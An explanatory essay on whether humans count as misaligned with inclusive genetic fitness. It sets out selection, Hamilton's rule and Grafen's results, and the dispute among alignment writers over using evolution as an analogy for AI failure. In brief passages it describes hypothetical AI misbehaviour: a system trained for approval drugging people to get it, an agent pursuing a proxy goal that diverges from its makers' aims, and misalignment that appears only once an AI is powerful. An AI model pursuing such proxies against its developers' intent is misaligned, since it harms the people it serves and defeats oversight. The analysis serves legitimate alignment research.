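# Whether Humans Are Misaligned with Inclusive Genetic Fitness

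## What is inclusive genetic fitness, and who says humans are misaligned with it?

In evolutionary biology, inclusive genetic fitness measures how much an organism helps its genes spread. It includes the organism's offspring and the help it gives to relatives, who carry many of the same genes, with close relatives counting for more than distant ones. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring genes that spread. Yet most people do not try to spread their genes, and many who could afford a large family have a small one or none.

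Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call this a failure of alignment, which in their field means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers want. They argue by analogy that natural selection selected for fitness but produced humans who pursue other things. Their opponents consider the result a success, citing the eight billion people who love their children. The two sides often have different kinds of fitness in mind, so the biology needs explaining first.

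### Genes, selection and fitness

Science News Explores' *Scientists Say* defines a gene as a segment of DNA that contains instructions for making proteins. Many genes come in more than one version, called alleles. A person inherits two alleles of each such gene, one from each parent, according to NHGRI's *Allele* (2025), a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

Natural selection changes how common alleles are. If an allele causes its carriers to leave more offspring than other members of the population, it tends to become more common in the next generation. Futuyma (2004), in *The Nature of Natural Selection*, describes the process as "nothing more than a statistical difference in reproductive rate" and wants to abolish the slogan "survival of the fittest". Survival is only a precondition for reproduction, since a sterile animal leaves no offspring however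 long it lives.

Fitness is the quantity biologists use to keep score, and they have a good many versions of it. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define absolute fitness as the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect to leave over one complete life cycle. Relative fitness compares that number with what others in the population leave. For organisms that reproduce without sex, the arithmetic is short:

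p′ = p × w / w̄

Here p is a type's current share of the population, p′ its expected share in the next generation, w the type's fitness and w̄ the average fitness of the population.

Suppose half of a population leaves 3 offspring each, the other half leaves 4, and the parents then die. The average is 3.5, so the 4-offspring type grows from 50% of the population to 0.5 × 4 / 3.5, or 57%. It reaches 64% in the next generation and 70% in the one after that. After seven generations, each founder of the 4-offspring type has 16,384 living descendants and each founder of the 3-offspring type has 2,187, so the 4-offspring type makes up about 88% of the population.

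Selection depends on how many offspring a type leaves relative to others, so a species can grow rapidly while some of its members lose ground genetically. The 3-offspring type tripled in number every generation, yet its share of the population fell from a half to 12%, and that share will keep falling as long as the difference in offspring persists. Smith and colleagues point out that real populations cannot keep growing like this, because crowding eventually reduces reproduction. If the total population stays constant and the ratio remains 3 to 4, members of the slower type leave an average of only 0.86 surviving offspring in the first generation, so the type shrinks in number as well as in share.

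Relative fitness has limits too. Smith and colleagues note that models that assign it set the population size externally, so the population never shrinks, however badly everyone does. They also note that relative fitness can't be compared across populations, so nobody can use it to show that humans are doing better than chimpanzees.

### Counting relatives

A worker honeybee has no offspring and spends her life collecting food for her mother's larvae. Rubin (2024) uses this example in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* to introduce the puzzle of how such behaviour could evolve. The biologist William Hamilton gave the standard answer in 1964. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same alleles, so an allele that makes its carriers help their relatives can spread through those relatives' offspring.

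How much the help counts depends on relatedness, written r. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines r as the probability that two individuals share copies of the same gene, inherited from a common ancestor, at a given place in the genome. It is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for full cousins. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that the relevant measure is shared variation within the breeding population, which is why these figures are much lower than the proportion of DNA people share with chimpanzees. A gene that every human carries gains nothing when someone helps one person rather than another.

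Hamilton's rule states when selection favours help:

r × b > c

The benefit b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and the cost c is the number the helper gives up. If a woman forgoes one child to help her full sister raise three extra children, r × b is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours the help. If she helped a cousin instead, r × b would be 1/8 × 3 = 3/8, and selection would work against it. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is said to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Those are the break-even numbers, since 2 × 1/2 and 8 × 1/8 both equal 1.

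Inclusive fitness applies the same calculation to an individual's whole life. It is the number of offspring the individual has, minus those due to help from others, plus relatedness times the number of extra offspring it causes others to have. Rubin gives the example of an animal that has three offspring, one of them due to a neighbour's help, and that causes the neighbour to have one more. Its inclusive fitness is 2 + r, or 2.5 if the neighbour is a full sibling. Nephews who would have been born and raised without a childless aunt therefore add nothing to her inclusive fitness.

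Inclusive fitness can be calculated only if reproductive success can be divided into parts that add up, each due to the behaviour of one individual. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, thinks that real populations are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, but that they come close under the kind of weak selection that Hamilton held responsible for complex adaptations. Where the condition holds, according to *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019), inclusive fitness is the quantity that organisms should appear designed to maximise. They can appear this way without having any idea of relatedness. A bird can satisfy Hamilton's rule just by feeding whatever is in its nest, because the chicks there are usually its own, though cuckoos exploit this habit.

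### Proxies and adaptation-executers

Yudkowsky brought this distinction into discussions of AI in 2007. He wrote in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) that organisms act on inherited drives and do not work out what would maximise their fitness. He credits the idea to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

Yudkowsky's example is the taste bud. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce and vital, and people who liked them left more descendants. In rich countries calories are now plentiful enough to do harm, but the taste for sugar and fat has not changed. He describes a path from chocolate to weight gain to fewer dates to fewer children. He gives no data for the later steps, but his point requires only that people keep liking sugar when it no longer increases their fitness.

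Sweetness here is a proxy, meaning something an organism is motivated to seek that correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions. Sex, status and the welfare of one's children are proxies in the same sense. Parents can love their children sincerely, but loving a child is different from spreading one's alleles, even though the two went together for most of human history.

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky gives a historical explanation for why selection did not produce creatures that want fitness itself. Animals were learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason abstractly. These early animals could not foresee that eating fat in autumn would help them survive the winter and breed in spring, but they could enjoy its taste immediately. When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things that already felt rewarding. Selection proceeds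 by small changes, and this was a small change to an existing brain. Organising the brain around fitness would have required rebuilding the whole motivational system. Early humans also knew too little about the causes of reproductive success to maximise inclusive fitness well; biologists have understood many of those causes only in the last century.

Yudkowsky also describes how true fitness-maximisers would behave. They would eat only because they had concluded that food was necessary for reproduction. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and then kill herself.

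### The dispute since 2022

The current argument began when Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, made human evolution his central analogy for how AI alignment could fail. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, objected that AI training can instil its criterion by a means that evolution lacked. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, replied that humans are a great success by evolution's standard, and Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, called humans "weirdly aligned" with it. Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. Smith and colleagues, writing for geneticists in April 2026, distinguished several measures of fitness that participants in this dispute tend to conflate. Whether humans are misaligned with fitness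 matters to arguments about AI because humans are, in Soares's view, the one real example of general intelligence emerging from optimisation. If selecting hard for one simple thing produced minds that want other things, then training an AI to behave well may do the same, and this may become apparent only once the AI is powerful. If humans count as a success, the example no longer works as a warning and may even be reassuring. Humans could also be misaligned with fitness and still be a poor guide to AI, if training differs from evolution in relevant ways.

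### The case that humans are misaligned

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Laid out in steps, his 2022 argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It worked through drives. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They could not reason about fitness, so such reasoning cannot have been what moved them.
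3. In the surroundings where the drives evolved, acting on them led to offspring, and the apes would have looked well aligned.
4. Humans later became able to understand fitness, to reason about how to increase it, and to remake their surroundings.
5. They did not adopt fitness as their goal. They turned their new abilities to satisfying the old drives, contraception being the standard example, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation.

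Human abilities carried over into new conditions, but humans' apparent alignment with inclusive genetic fitness did not. Soares expects the same to happen with AI. Yudkowsky made a similar argument that year.

The argument depends most on its fifth step. Soares supports it by saying that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to rewire themselves to enjoy a meal only insofar as it serves reproduction. He cites no survey, though the claim about meals hardly needs one. Children are a harder case because the drive involved is much closer to fitness.

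The book puts more emphasis on how unpredictable the result was. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection gave them a liking for the taste of sugar, not an inherent desire for calories. Once people controlled their surroundings, they made sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Someone who knew only the rules of selection could hardly have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI developers to be in the same position. A system trained to win people's approval might, given more power, drug them into expressing it.

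The summary's other example, the peacock's tail, is weaker because it shows only that selection has surprising products, not that a creature can pursue something at the expense of its fitness. The tail makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch, but selection favours reproduction, and a tail that attracts enough mates raises fitness even if it shortens life.

### The case that humans are aligned

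Cannell judges evolution by its results. The disaster that people fear from AI is human extinction, which would score zero by human standards. The equivalent disaster for evolution would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. Humans instead became one of the most numerous large animals ever. On this view, it hardly matters that people don't think about fitness while they eat or have sex, because that is a detail of the mechanism, and a brain that explicitly calculated fitness might well have left fewer descendants.

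Cannell also argues that several drives push people towards reproduction, so where one fails in some individuals, others may still work. Some people consciously want a lineage, and he mentions the old nobility, with its talk of bloodlines, as an example. If the other drives began to fail widely, any genes that dispose people to want descendants would become more common, and the population would shift back towards having children.

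Grace reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She grants that if people cared about spreading their genes, they would be using their present wealth to raise families of fifty. But she thinks natural selection, in its broadest sense, favours whatever continues to exist. By that standard humanity may do extremely well, perhaps spreading to other galaxies, though she allows that it may also destroy itself.

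Pope argues that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so evolution could not attach a reward to it, whereas AI systems encounter human values directly during training. This argument does not require humans to be aligned with inclusive fitness. In 2007, Yudkowsky used much the same fact about ancestral humans to explain why people have proxies for fitness at all. He and Pope agree about the history but disagree about whether AI development will repeat it.

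Critics of Cannell and Grace mostly returned to relative fitness. One, in the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment*, imagined an allele whose carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, though each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. The allele spreads until every member carries it, even if the species then dies out. An allele with the opposite effects disappears, though it would have made the species more numerous. The critic conceded that selection comes closer to favouring sheer numbers while a species still has room to expand. Cannell answered that the choice of measure makes no difference, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable one.

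That answer is too quick. In the example of 3 and 4 offspring, the slower type has more descendants each generation, but its share of the population shrinks toward zero. Cannell counts descendants, while his critics look at shares. Neither measure tests Soares's claim about motives, since a person can leave many descendants without caring about genes, or care about them a great deal and leave none.

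## Can anyone be misaligned with a process that has no goals?

Alignment normally concerns two parties that both have goals, such as a developer and an AI system. Natural selection is only a difference in reproductive rates and has no goals. Anyone who says that humans have failed evolution, or served it well, therefore has to supply a standard in place of the missing goal.

Biologists still talk about goals. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* defends the habit within limits, recommending that they ask what a gene is "trying" to do without attributing feelings to it. The method, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. These predictions can be good even when the thing has no desires.

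*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* distinguishes two roles for fitness. Biologists use it to measure how traits spread through a population, and also as the supposed goal that explains why the parts of an organism work together. The best-known objection to the argument from evolution starts from the point that even a perfectly accurate measure need not be anyone's goal.

### Breeding moths

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala (2023) imagines breeding peppered moths for a light colour. One gene has a light allele, B1, and a dark allele, B2. From 100 moths, the breeder picks all the B1B1 moths, three quarters of the B1B2 moths and half of the B2B2 moths, since colour also depends on other things. Only the chosen moths breed, and each contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm).

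| Alleles | Moths | Breeding | B1 gametes | B2 gametes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1B2 | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2B2 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The original moths carried 120 copies of B1, which became 5,400, so B1 has a fitness of 5,400 / 120 = 45. The 80 copies of B2 became 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The average fitness over all 200 copies is 40, and B1's share rises from 60% to 0.6 × 45 / 40 = 67.5%. If the breeder applies the same rule to the next generation, the average rises to about 41.9.

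Fitness went up, but the breeder was selecting for light moths, not for fitness. The figures 45 and 32.5 reflect how strongly the breeder favoured one allele over the other, and a breeder with the opposite preference would have given B2 the higher number. Whatever a breeder selects has the highest fitness by definition. Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds that eat the more visible moths. The arithmetic stays the same, so he thinks it more informative to say that natural selection optimised the moths' colour than that it optimised their fitness.

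The favoured trait also keeps changing. Light moths were the norm in England until factory soot made dark ones harder to see, and light ones became common again when the air cleared. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Sotala gives a textbook example of bushes that evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take over their water and nutrients. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another while still putting resources into wood, and they bear less fruit than the bushes did. In some bacteria, the favoured traits change in a cycle. Producing a toxin and its antidote is an advantage until all the survivors are immune, at which point making the toxin wastes energy. Later, making the antidote wastes energy too, and once no bacteria make it, producing the toxin becomes an advantage again.

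Sotala infers that selection had no single target. It favoured many particular traits at different times, including caring about one's offspring, which people still do. When people put other things first, he says, they are acting on other motives that selection also favoured.

The commenter leogao accepted most of the biology but rejected the inference, arguing that the colour favoured by selection is not random. A breeder starts with a preferred colour and arranges which animals survive to match it. In the wild, the state of the trees determines which moths the birds miss, and therefore which colour is favoured.

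This reply seems right to me only if the two cases differ in some testable way, and they do.

A breeder who selects light moths will keep picking them if the walls of the shed are blackened, but if the trees are blackened, natural selection switches to favouring dark moths. The favoured moths are always the ones that leave more offspring, which is a good reason to call reproduction the target and colour a means to it. The trees and the bacteria also fit this description, because at each stage the spreading type out-reproduces its rivals, even while average reproduction falls.

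Another commenter noted that Sotala's reasoning would imply that AI training has no objective either, since each training step only adjusts the system to reduce its errors on the current batch of examples. Sotala's essay contrasts evolution with AI developers, who keep their criterion fixed. leogao objected that the tactics favoured by training can change too. For example, AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, may stop gaining from a trick once its opponents learn to counter it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo was still rewarded for winning throughout its training, whereas the bacteria were like a player rewarded first for winning and then for losing. But this comparison treats producing toxin as winning. If winning means leaving descendants, the bacteria were rewarded for it throughout.

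When leogao pressed him, Sotala separated two claims that his essay had treated as one. He accepts the weak claim, that a drive which evolved because it raised fitness will persist after it stops doing so. The strong claim is that people now do things completely unrelated to what selection favoured, so an AI trained towards some goal will probably depart from it beyond recognition. Sotala rejects this because the old motives are still recognisable. Ancient people hated disease, for example, and he thinks they would have cheered on the doctors who eradicated smallpox.

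The weak claim was leogao's whole argument. Drives such as curiosity or the fear of death specify hardly any actions and leave the method to reasoning. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly when new methods appear, as it did with smallpox, even though no new drive has evolved. Sotala looks at whether the motive has continued, while leogao looks at what it now brings about. Neither thinks most people pursue fitness itself.

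### Selection-misalignment

In his dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre first argued that humans are misaligned with evolution, then gave up the word "misaligned" while keeping most of his argument. He was not persuaded by Cannell that humans are a success, but he came to doubt that evolution has a utility function, meaning a ranking of possible futures from worse to better. Evolution does not plan ahead or favor any particular long-run outcome.

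He compares it to a program that searches for computer chip layouts with little delay. The program finds exceptionally fast layouts, so it certainly optimises, but it has no preferences about what happens to the world once somebody builds the chip. People who make AI do have such preferences, and he therefore distinguishes two relationships:

- **Values-misalignment:** an agent makes another agent, which goes off and tramples the first one's goals.
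- **Selection-misalignment:** a powerful process selects for X and produces an agent, capable of general planning, that pursues something else.

Values-misalignment cannot hold between humans and evolution, because evolution is not an agent. TekhneMakre thinks selection-misalignment does hold between them. An agent is selection-misaligned when its goals go along with what it was selected for only under the conditions in which the selection took place.

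Cannell replied that any process which pushes the world in a consistent direction is an optimiser, and that the direction is its utility function. The DNA of living things is much more compressible than random sequences, which he took as a sign of how much optimisation has gone into it. TekhneMakre agreed about the optimisation but objected that a direction of change is not a view about which futures are good. Cannell's compression argument does not address this objection.

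They also had different processes in mind. TekhneMakre uses "General Evolution" for the tendency of any pattern that multiplies to become common, and "Lineage Evolution" for the history from the first life form to one living species. He holds that humans are selection-misaligned with their own lineage's evolution, since nearly all the selection that shaped them happened within that lineage. General Evolution contributed too little of that selection for a comparison with it to mean much.

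The new term removes any suggestion of disobedience, but we still have to establish what X was and what people try to do. The evidence about people's aims comes from psychology and behaviour. What X was is a question for biology, and the disputants have proposed several candidates.

### Four candidates for the target

Gene frequency is the most conservative choice. Biologists track it with the Price equation, which Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, takes as his starting point:

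w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(wᵢ × Δpᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of an individual's alleles, at some place in the genome, that are of the type in question, and p̄ is the population average. Similarly, wᵢ is the individual's reproductive success, counted in successful gametes per set of chromosomes, and w̄ is its average. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the allele reproduce more. The last term covers differences between a parent's alleles and those in its gametes, and averages zero if inheritance is fair. For Sotala's moths the covariance is 3 and w̄ is 40, so B1's frequency rises by 3 / 40 = 0.075, from 60% to 67.5%.

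The shares of all the alleles at one place in the genome always add up to 100%, so humanity as a whole cannot do well or badly by this standard. Only alleles, and the people who carry them, can do better or worse than one another. Anyone who praises the species for its large population, as Cannell does, is using a different standard.

Gene copies, in the sense of DNA molecules, matter only insofar as they end up in new individuals, because extra DNA in a body that leaves no offspring is lost when that body dies. If the target were simply the number of copies, an animal could do very well by packing spare copies of its genome into every cell, which would take few resources. Animals do not do this, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei as they mature.

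That difficulty leads some people to focus on heritable traits, whatever material carries them. In an older sense of the word, which goes back to Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance, a gene is a unit that offspring inherit and that affects their traits. Passing on one's traits is then the same as spreading one's genes. They argue that most people want a future with many people who resemble them in body and mind, and therefore want roughly what selection favoured.

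The biology is sound, apart from awkward cases such as transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, but the conclusion about people does not follow. Most of what would make future people recognisably human is common to everyone alive, and selection within a population acts only on differences. Someone who wants humanity to continue can therefore be satisfied just as well by other people's children as by their own. To want fitness, they would need the much odder wish that their own distinctive heritable traits become more common than other people's.

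Grace's candidate is continued existence, and not only of genes. Memorable ideas, tools that people can copy, and rocks at the bottom of mountains all exist because they are the sort of thing that comes about and lasts. She is struck that a collection of urges that worked in 200,000 BC might carry a species to other galaxies, which is a very narrow target.

One critic answered that this amounts to group selection, the idea that traits evolve because they benefit a whole group. The Price equation has no term for how long a population lasts or how large it grows, which is why an allele can spread through a species that is dying out. Another reader pointed out that surviving and expanding are useful for almost any purpose, so a species with different aims might do both. Grace can use "natural selection" in her wide sense, but a species lasting a long time is weak evidence that its members pursue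 what shaped their brains.

Another reply to Grace is that selection may not have one true target. Until now, selection among animals has only benefited genes made of DNA. Suppose people's descendants replace their DNA with some other material. They would fail if the target was genes made of DNA, but succeed if it was genes made of any material. Both descriptions of the target fit the past equally well, so we cannot tell from the past which is correct.

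A commenter on Sotala's essay described an AI experiment with the same ambiguity. Researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The mouse failed if the target was the cheese, but it did exactly what its training had reinforced if the target was the corner.

The three candidates (allele frequencies, gene copies and heritable traits) give different answers about humanity as a whole and about descendants without DNA. They give the same answer about a woman who has no children and does nothing to help her relatives have any, because she contributes nothing to any of the three in the next generation.

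### When organisms behave as if they were maximising fitness

Inclusive fitness is an especially good candidate for the target because biologists have worked out conditions under which selection produces organisms that look designed to maximise it. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) treats an account of what adaptations are for as a central achievement of Darwin's theory and a source of testable predictions.

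The fullest early argument is Grafen's. In the Price equation, an individual's reproductive success includes the effects of everyone else's behaviour on it. Grafen rearranges the sum to credit each effect to the individual who causes it, weighted by relatedness. Separately, he describes an imaginary decision-maker who picks, from the strategies available, the one with the highest expected inclusive fitness. He then proves four links between the two:

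1. If every individual plays a best strategy, gene frequencies stay the same on average and no available mutant would spread.
2. If all individuals do equally well but could do better, gene frequencies stay the same on average, but some available mutant would spread.
3. If some individuals do better than others, the expected change in an allele's frequency equals its covariance with inclusive fitness.
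4. If there is no selection under way and no available mutant would spread, every individual is playing a best strategy.

An animal following its best strategy can behave as though it had estimated probabilities and revised them on new evidence, even though a reflex would be enough to produce the behavior. In Grafen's example, an animal that hides has a payoff of 0.9. If it eats, it gets 1.05 when no predator is near and an average of 0.84 when one is, because it then has a 20% chance of being killed. Eating is therefore better as long as the chance of a nearby predator is below 5/7, or about 71%. If the rustling of the reeds gives some clue to the predator's position, an animal with good enough hearing does best by adjusting its behavior to the sound.

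Grafen's result depends on strong assumptions. Social effects must be additive, as the calculation of inclusive fitness already requires. Everyone must also face the same set of problems, and a strategy's payoff must not depend on how common it is. Even then, the result does not imply that the population's average fitness reaches a maximum.

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, put the same question in terms of a game in which two organisms can each help the other. Suppose that helping leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and its partner with 3 more, and that relatedness is 1/2. The table scores the actor's options in three ways: by its own offspring, by its own plus half its partner's, and by an average of what it gets and what it would get if its partner did the same as it did.

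| Actor | Partner | Own offspring | Own plus half of partner's | Average with "same choice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Does not help | Helps | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Helps | Does not help | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does not help | Does not help | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An actor who cares only about its own offspring never helps, whatever its partner does, while an actor with either of the other scores always helps. Since r × b is 1.5 and c is 1, Hamilton's rule also implies that helping will spread, so inclusive fitness correctly predicts the outcome. The score in the last column predicts it too, although it gives no weight to the partner's offspring. Even where organisms behave exactly like maximisers, their behaviour does not reveal which goal they have, or whether they have one. Okasha and Martens add that matters become more complicated when two helpers together produce more,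 or less, than the sum of their separate contributions.

In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) report the most sceptical result. They model a population that lives in small patches, with some offspring migrating between them, and find no simple goal that individuals will always appear to maximise. Selection in their model maximises a gene's success over many generations while the gene is rare. That success depends on how many neighbours carry the same gene, which depends on how the gene did in earlier generations, and no individual controls that.

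They give a counterexample with two adults per patch. An individual's expected number of offspring, before competition for places, is

f = φ(1 + αx − βxy − γx²)

where x is its own level of some behaviour, y is its neighbour's, and the other letters are constants. With α = 1, β = 2, γ = 0.01 and little migration, there is a level of x that no mutant can displace. Yet an individual trying to maximise its own fitness plus its neighbour's, weighted by relatedness, would do better by abandoning it. With β = −1 and γ = 0.5, such an individual would stay put, but a mutant could invade.

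When selection is weak, individuals in almost any kind of game behave as if they were maximising a mixture of their own payoff, the payoff each would get if everyone in the patch acted as they do, and their lead over their neighbours. In one version of the model, with two adults per patch and half of all offspring migrating, the weights are about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.10. The lead over neighbours matters because neighbours' offspring compete for the same places.

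*Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (2021) argues that these failures do not concern inclusive fitness. The quantity in the counterexample includes all of a neighbour's offspring, whereas Hamilton counted only those caused by the individual's own behaviour. The reply argues that a function closer to Hamilton's definition does reach its maximum at equilibrium if organisms can choose randomly between strategies.

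Biologists still argue over that definition. Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, want to credit organisms with all their own offspring, including those due to relatives' help, as well as with their effects on relatives. They think that organisms maximise this sum under much broader conditions. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, object that the sum counts some offspring twice. If an allele makes full siblings help one another, each carrier gets credit for both the help it gives and the help it receives, b/2 + b/2 − c. Selection would then seem to favour helping whenever b exceeds c, when in fact b/2 has to exceed c. Fromhage and Jennions propose to avoid this by asking what would have happened if the individual alone had acted differently, but Wild and West think that such corrections only make two errors cancel out.

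Wild and West argue that selection can lead organisms to maximise a quantity only if the organism has full control of it and selection favours genes that increase it. They argue that inclusive fitness meets both conditions, though they too call the idea that organisms appear designed to maximise fitness an approximation. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* concedes that other quantities, such as offspring number, predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. Birch doubts that selection reliably brings organisms close to the optimum, because its power to improve them depends on a stable environment, how much chance affects gene frequencies and the genetics of the trait.

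The stability requirement matters most for humans. Grafen's fourth result applies only at an equilibrium where no available mutant would spread. If an allele that made people want one more child would spread today, people are not at that equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to act like fitness-maximisers now, even if their ancestors did.

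## Should humans be judged by their results or by their motives?

Whether a person counts as aligned with fitness depends on whether we judge by results or motives. People who think humans are aligned usually look at how well genes actually spread, while those who think humans are misaligned usually look at whether anyone wants their genes to spread for its own sake.

Outcomes can be judged for a species, by its numbers and survival, or for an individual, by how close its inclusive fitness comes to what it could have attained with the opportunities it had. A further test is robustness, meaning whether what people want would still spread their genes if people became much more powerful or their surroundings changed.

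### Four standards and four cases

| Case | Species' success | Individual attainment | Desire for fitness itself | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly | High, for a common species | Usually near its limit | None | Low |
| Childless monk | High | Low, unless he helps relatives a great deal | Usually none | Nothing to preserve |
| Father of ten who never thinks of genes | High | High, but below his limit | None | Depends on why he had ten |
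| Deliberate mass sperm donor | High | Very high | Present, if spreading his genes is the point | Probably the highest |

The monk and the donor belong to the same flourishing species, so the species' success tells us nothing about either of them.

A dragonfly cannot want fitness because it has no concept of it, so its lack of that desire is no sign that anything has gone wrong. Humans are not unusual in lacking the desire either, but Soares finds it significant that they could adopt the goal and mostly don't. The dragonfly's behavior is not very robust, because it finds water by how the surface reflects light and sometimes lays its eggs on a shiny car roof.

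The monk's result depends on his family. If he would otherwise have had three children, his full siblings would have to raise six extra children because of him to make up for them, since a niece or nephew counts half as much as a child of his own. His motives are a separate matter, since he may long for descendants and still keep his vow.

A man with ten children may have had them because he adores children, because he follows the teaching of his church, or because he had no access to contraception. All three explanations fit his ten children, but they predict different numbers for his sons once contraception is cheap and the church has lost its influence. His family size is therefore good evidence of his fitness but poor evidence of how robust that fitness is to such changes.

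The sperm donor comes closest to passing every test, but only if he wants his alleles to become more common than other people's. He might instead want money or admiration, or want to help infertile couples. Even a man who wants hundreds of living offspring might not care about allele frequency.

### Cannell's score

Cannell thinks only humanity's score by evolution's standard matters. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, his dialogue with TekhneMakre, he states the argument more formally. E is the value of the world by evolution's standard, and B is its value by the standard of human brains, which pursue proxies. People have been remaking the world to increase B for about ten thousand years. Cannell argues that E should have collapsed if the two were badly at odds, but it rose enormously. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he puts humanity's score at more than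 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He concludes that whatever misalignment exists has had little net effect.

This shows that pursuing B has not been disastrous for E so far, but not that the misalignment is small compared with what people could have attained. Suppose that an ordinary ape species scores 1, humans score 10,000, and equally clever humans who cared only about fitness would have scored 1,000,000. Humans would then have an excellent score but would have missed 99% of what was available. Cannell's argument puts no limit on how high the score of the fitness-only humans could be.

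TekhneMakre raised an objection similar to one Grace faced, that a high score may come from power rather than shared aims. People develop technology for many reasons, and for a while the power it brings leads to more copies of their DNA. He thinks we can learn what humans want only by looking at what they do once they no longer need to pursue means such as technology and power.

A commenter guessed that a good future would reach about 1% of the maximum by evolution's standard. Cannell did not see this as a problem, because by success he means only avoiding extinction or something near it. He said nobody calls the richest people in the world failures at being wealthy for having only $100 billion out of a possible $100 trillion or so (0.1%). His low standard suits an argument with people who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone, but a species can easily meet it while most of its members ignore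 their genetic interests.

### Failing and not trying

TekhneMakre argued that people obviously fail to make their genes as common as they could with the opportunities they have, and that they often know this and choose it. Cannell replied that individual failure is normal, since selection can't work unless some individuals do worse than others. He said that only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce in many species, and estimated, without giving a source, that over half of women and perhaps under half of men do. He also holds that a population can be perfectly aligned when nearly all its members are not.

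TekhneMakre then asked what would have happened if the individual had tried to have offspring. Most animals that leave no offspring would have left none however hard they tried, whereas many childless people could obviously have had children. Cannell answered with a line from *Star Wars*: "Do. Or do not. There is no try." On his account, an early death and a decision not to reproduce are both failures and differ only in which organ failed.

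Cannell is right that results are what matter for predicting which alleles will spread. A salmon that a bear eats on the way upstream and a healthy person who uses contraception for life both leave no offspring, so the two cases are equivalent for selection. But only the person's case is evidence about motives, which were the subject of Soares's original argument. TekhneMakre made this reply in the dialogue, and Cannell's account of organs doesn't address it.

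TekhneMakre listed four signs that people are not trying to maximise fitness:

1. Men are rarely very interested in donating sperm.
2. Very many people avoid pregnancy although they could raise children.
3. He feels revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of himself, and expects that others do too.
4. He and others actively hope to end the arrangement under which DNA copies itself.

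The first two concern behaviour and are strong evidence that few people maximise fitness. The other two are weaker evidence because they rely on TekhneMakre's report of his own feelings and his guess at how many people share them.

Cannell's counterexamples were men who go to great lengths to father children by sperm donation for little or no pay, some of whom commit serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepted most of these and added Genghis Khan and women who freely decide to have a dozen children, but thought such people were very rare. They disagreed about Elon Musk, who Cannell said was heading for very high fitness without consciously aiming at it. TekhneMakre agreed that Musk is evidence that something in people tracks how many offspring they have, but did not agree that he is optimising hard for it, since he could father many more by donating sperm.

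This rests on a disagreement about what a brain could do at best. Cannell argues that proxies work better than explicit calculation because a human brain runs on about 20 watts. That is a good reason not to expect people to calculate fitness in daily life, but it does not explain why they pass up large, easy gains that need hardly any calculation, such as a free visit to a sperm bank.

### Intentions and the future

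TekhneMakre argued that humans will score very low on fitness once they have the power to get what they want, because they say they want something else and are visibly working towards it. Cannell called this circular, arguing that the claim that human success is temporary assumes the disaster it is supposed to prove, and that evidence has to come from the past. TekhneMakre replied that the intentions people have stated and felt are already part of the past, and are evidence of what they intend.

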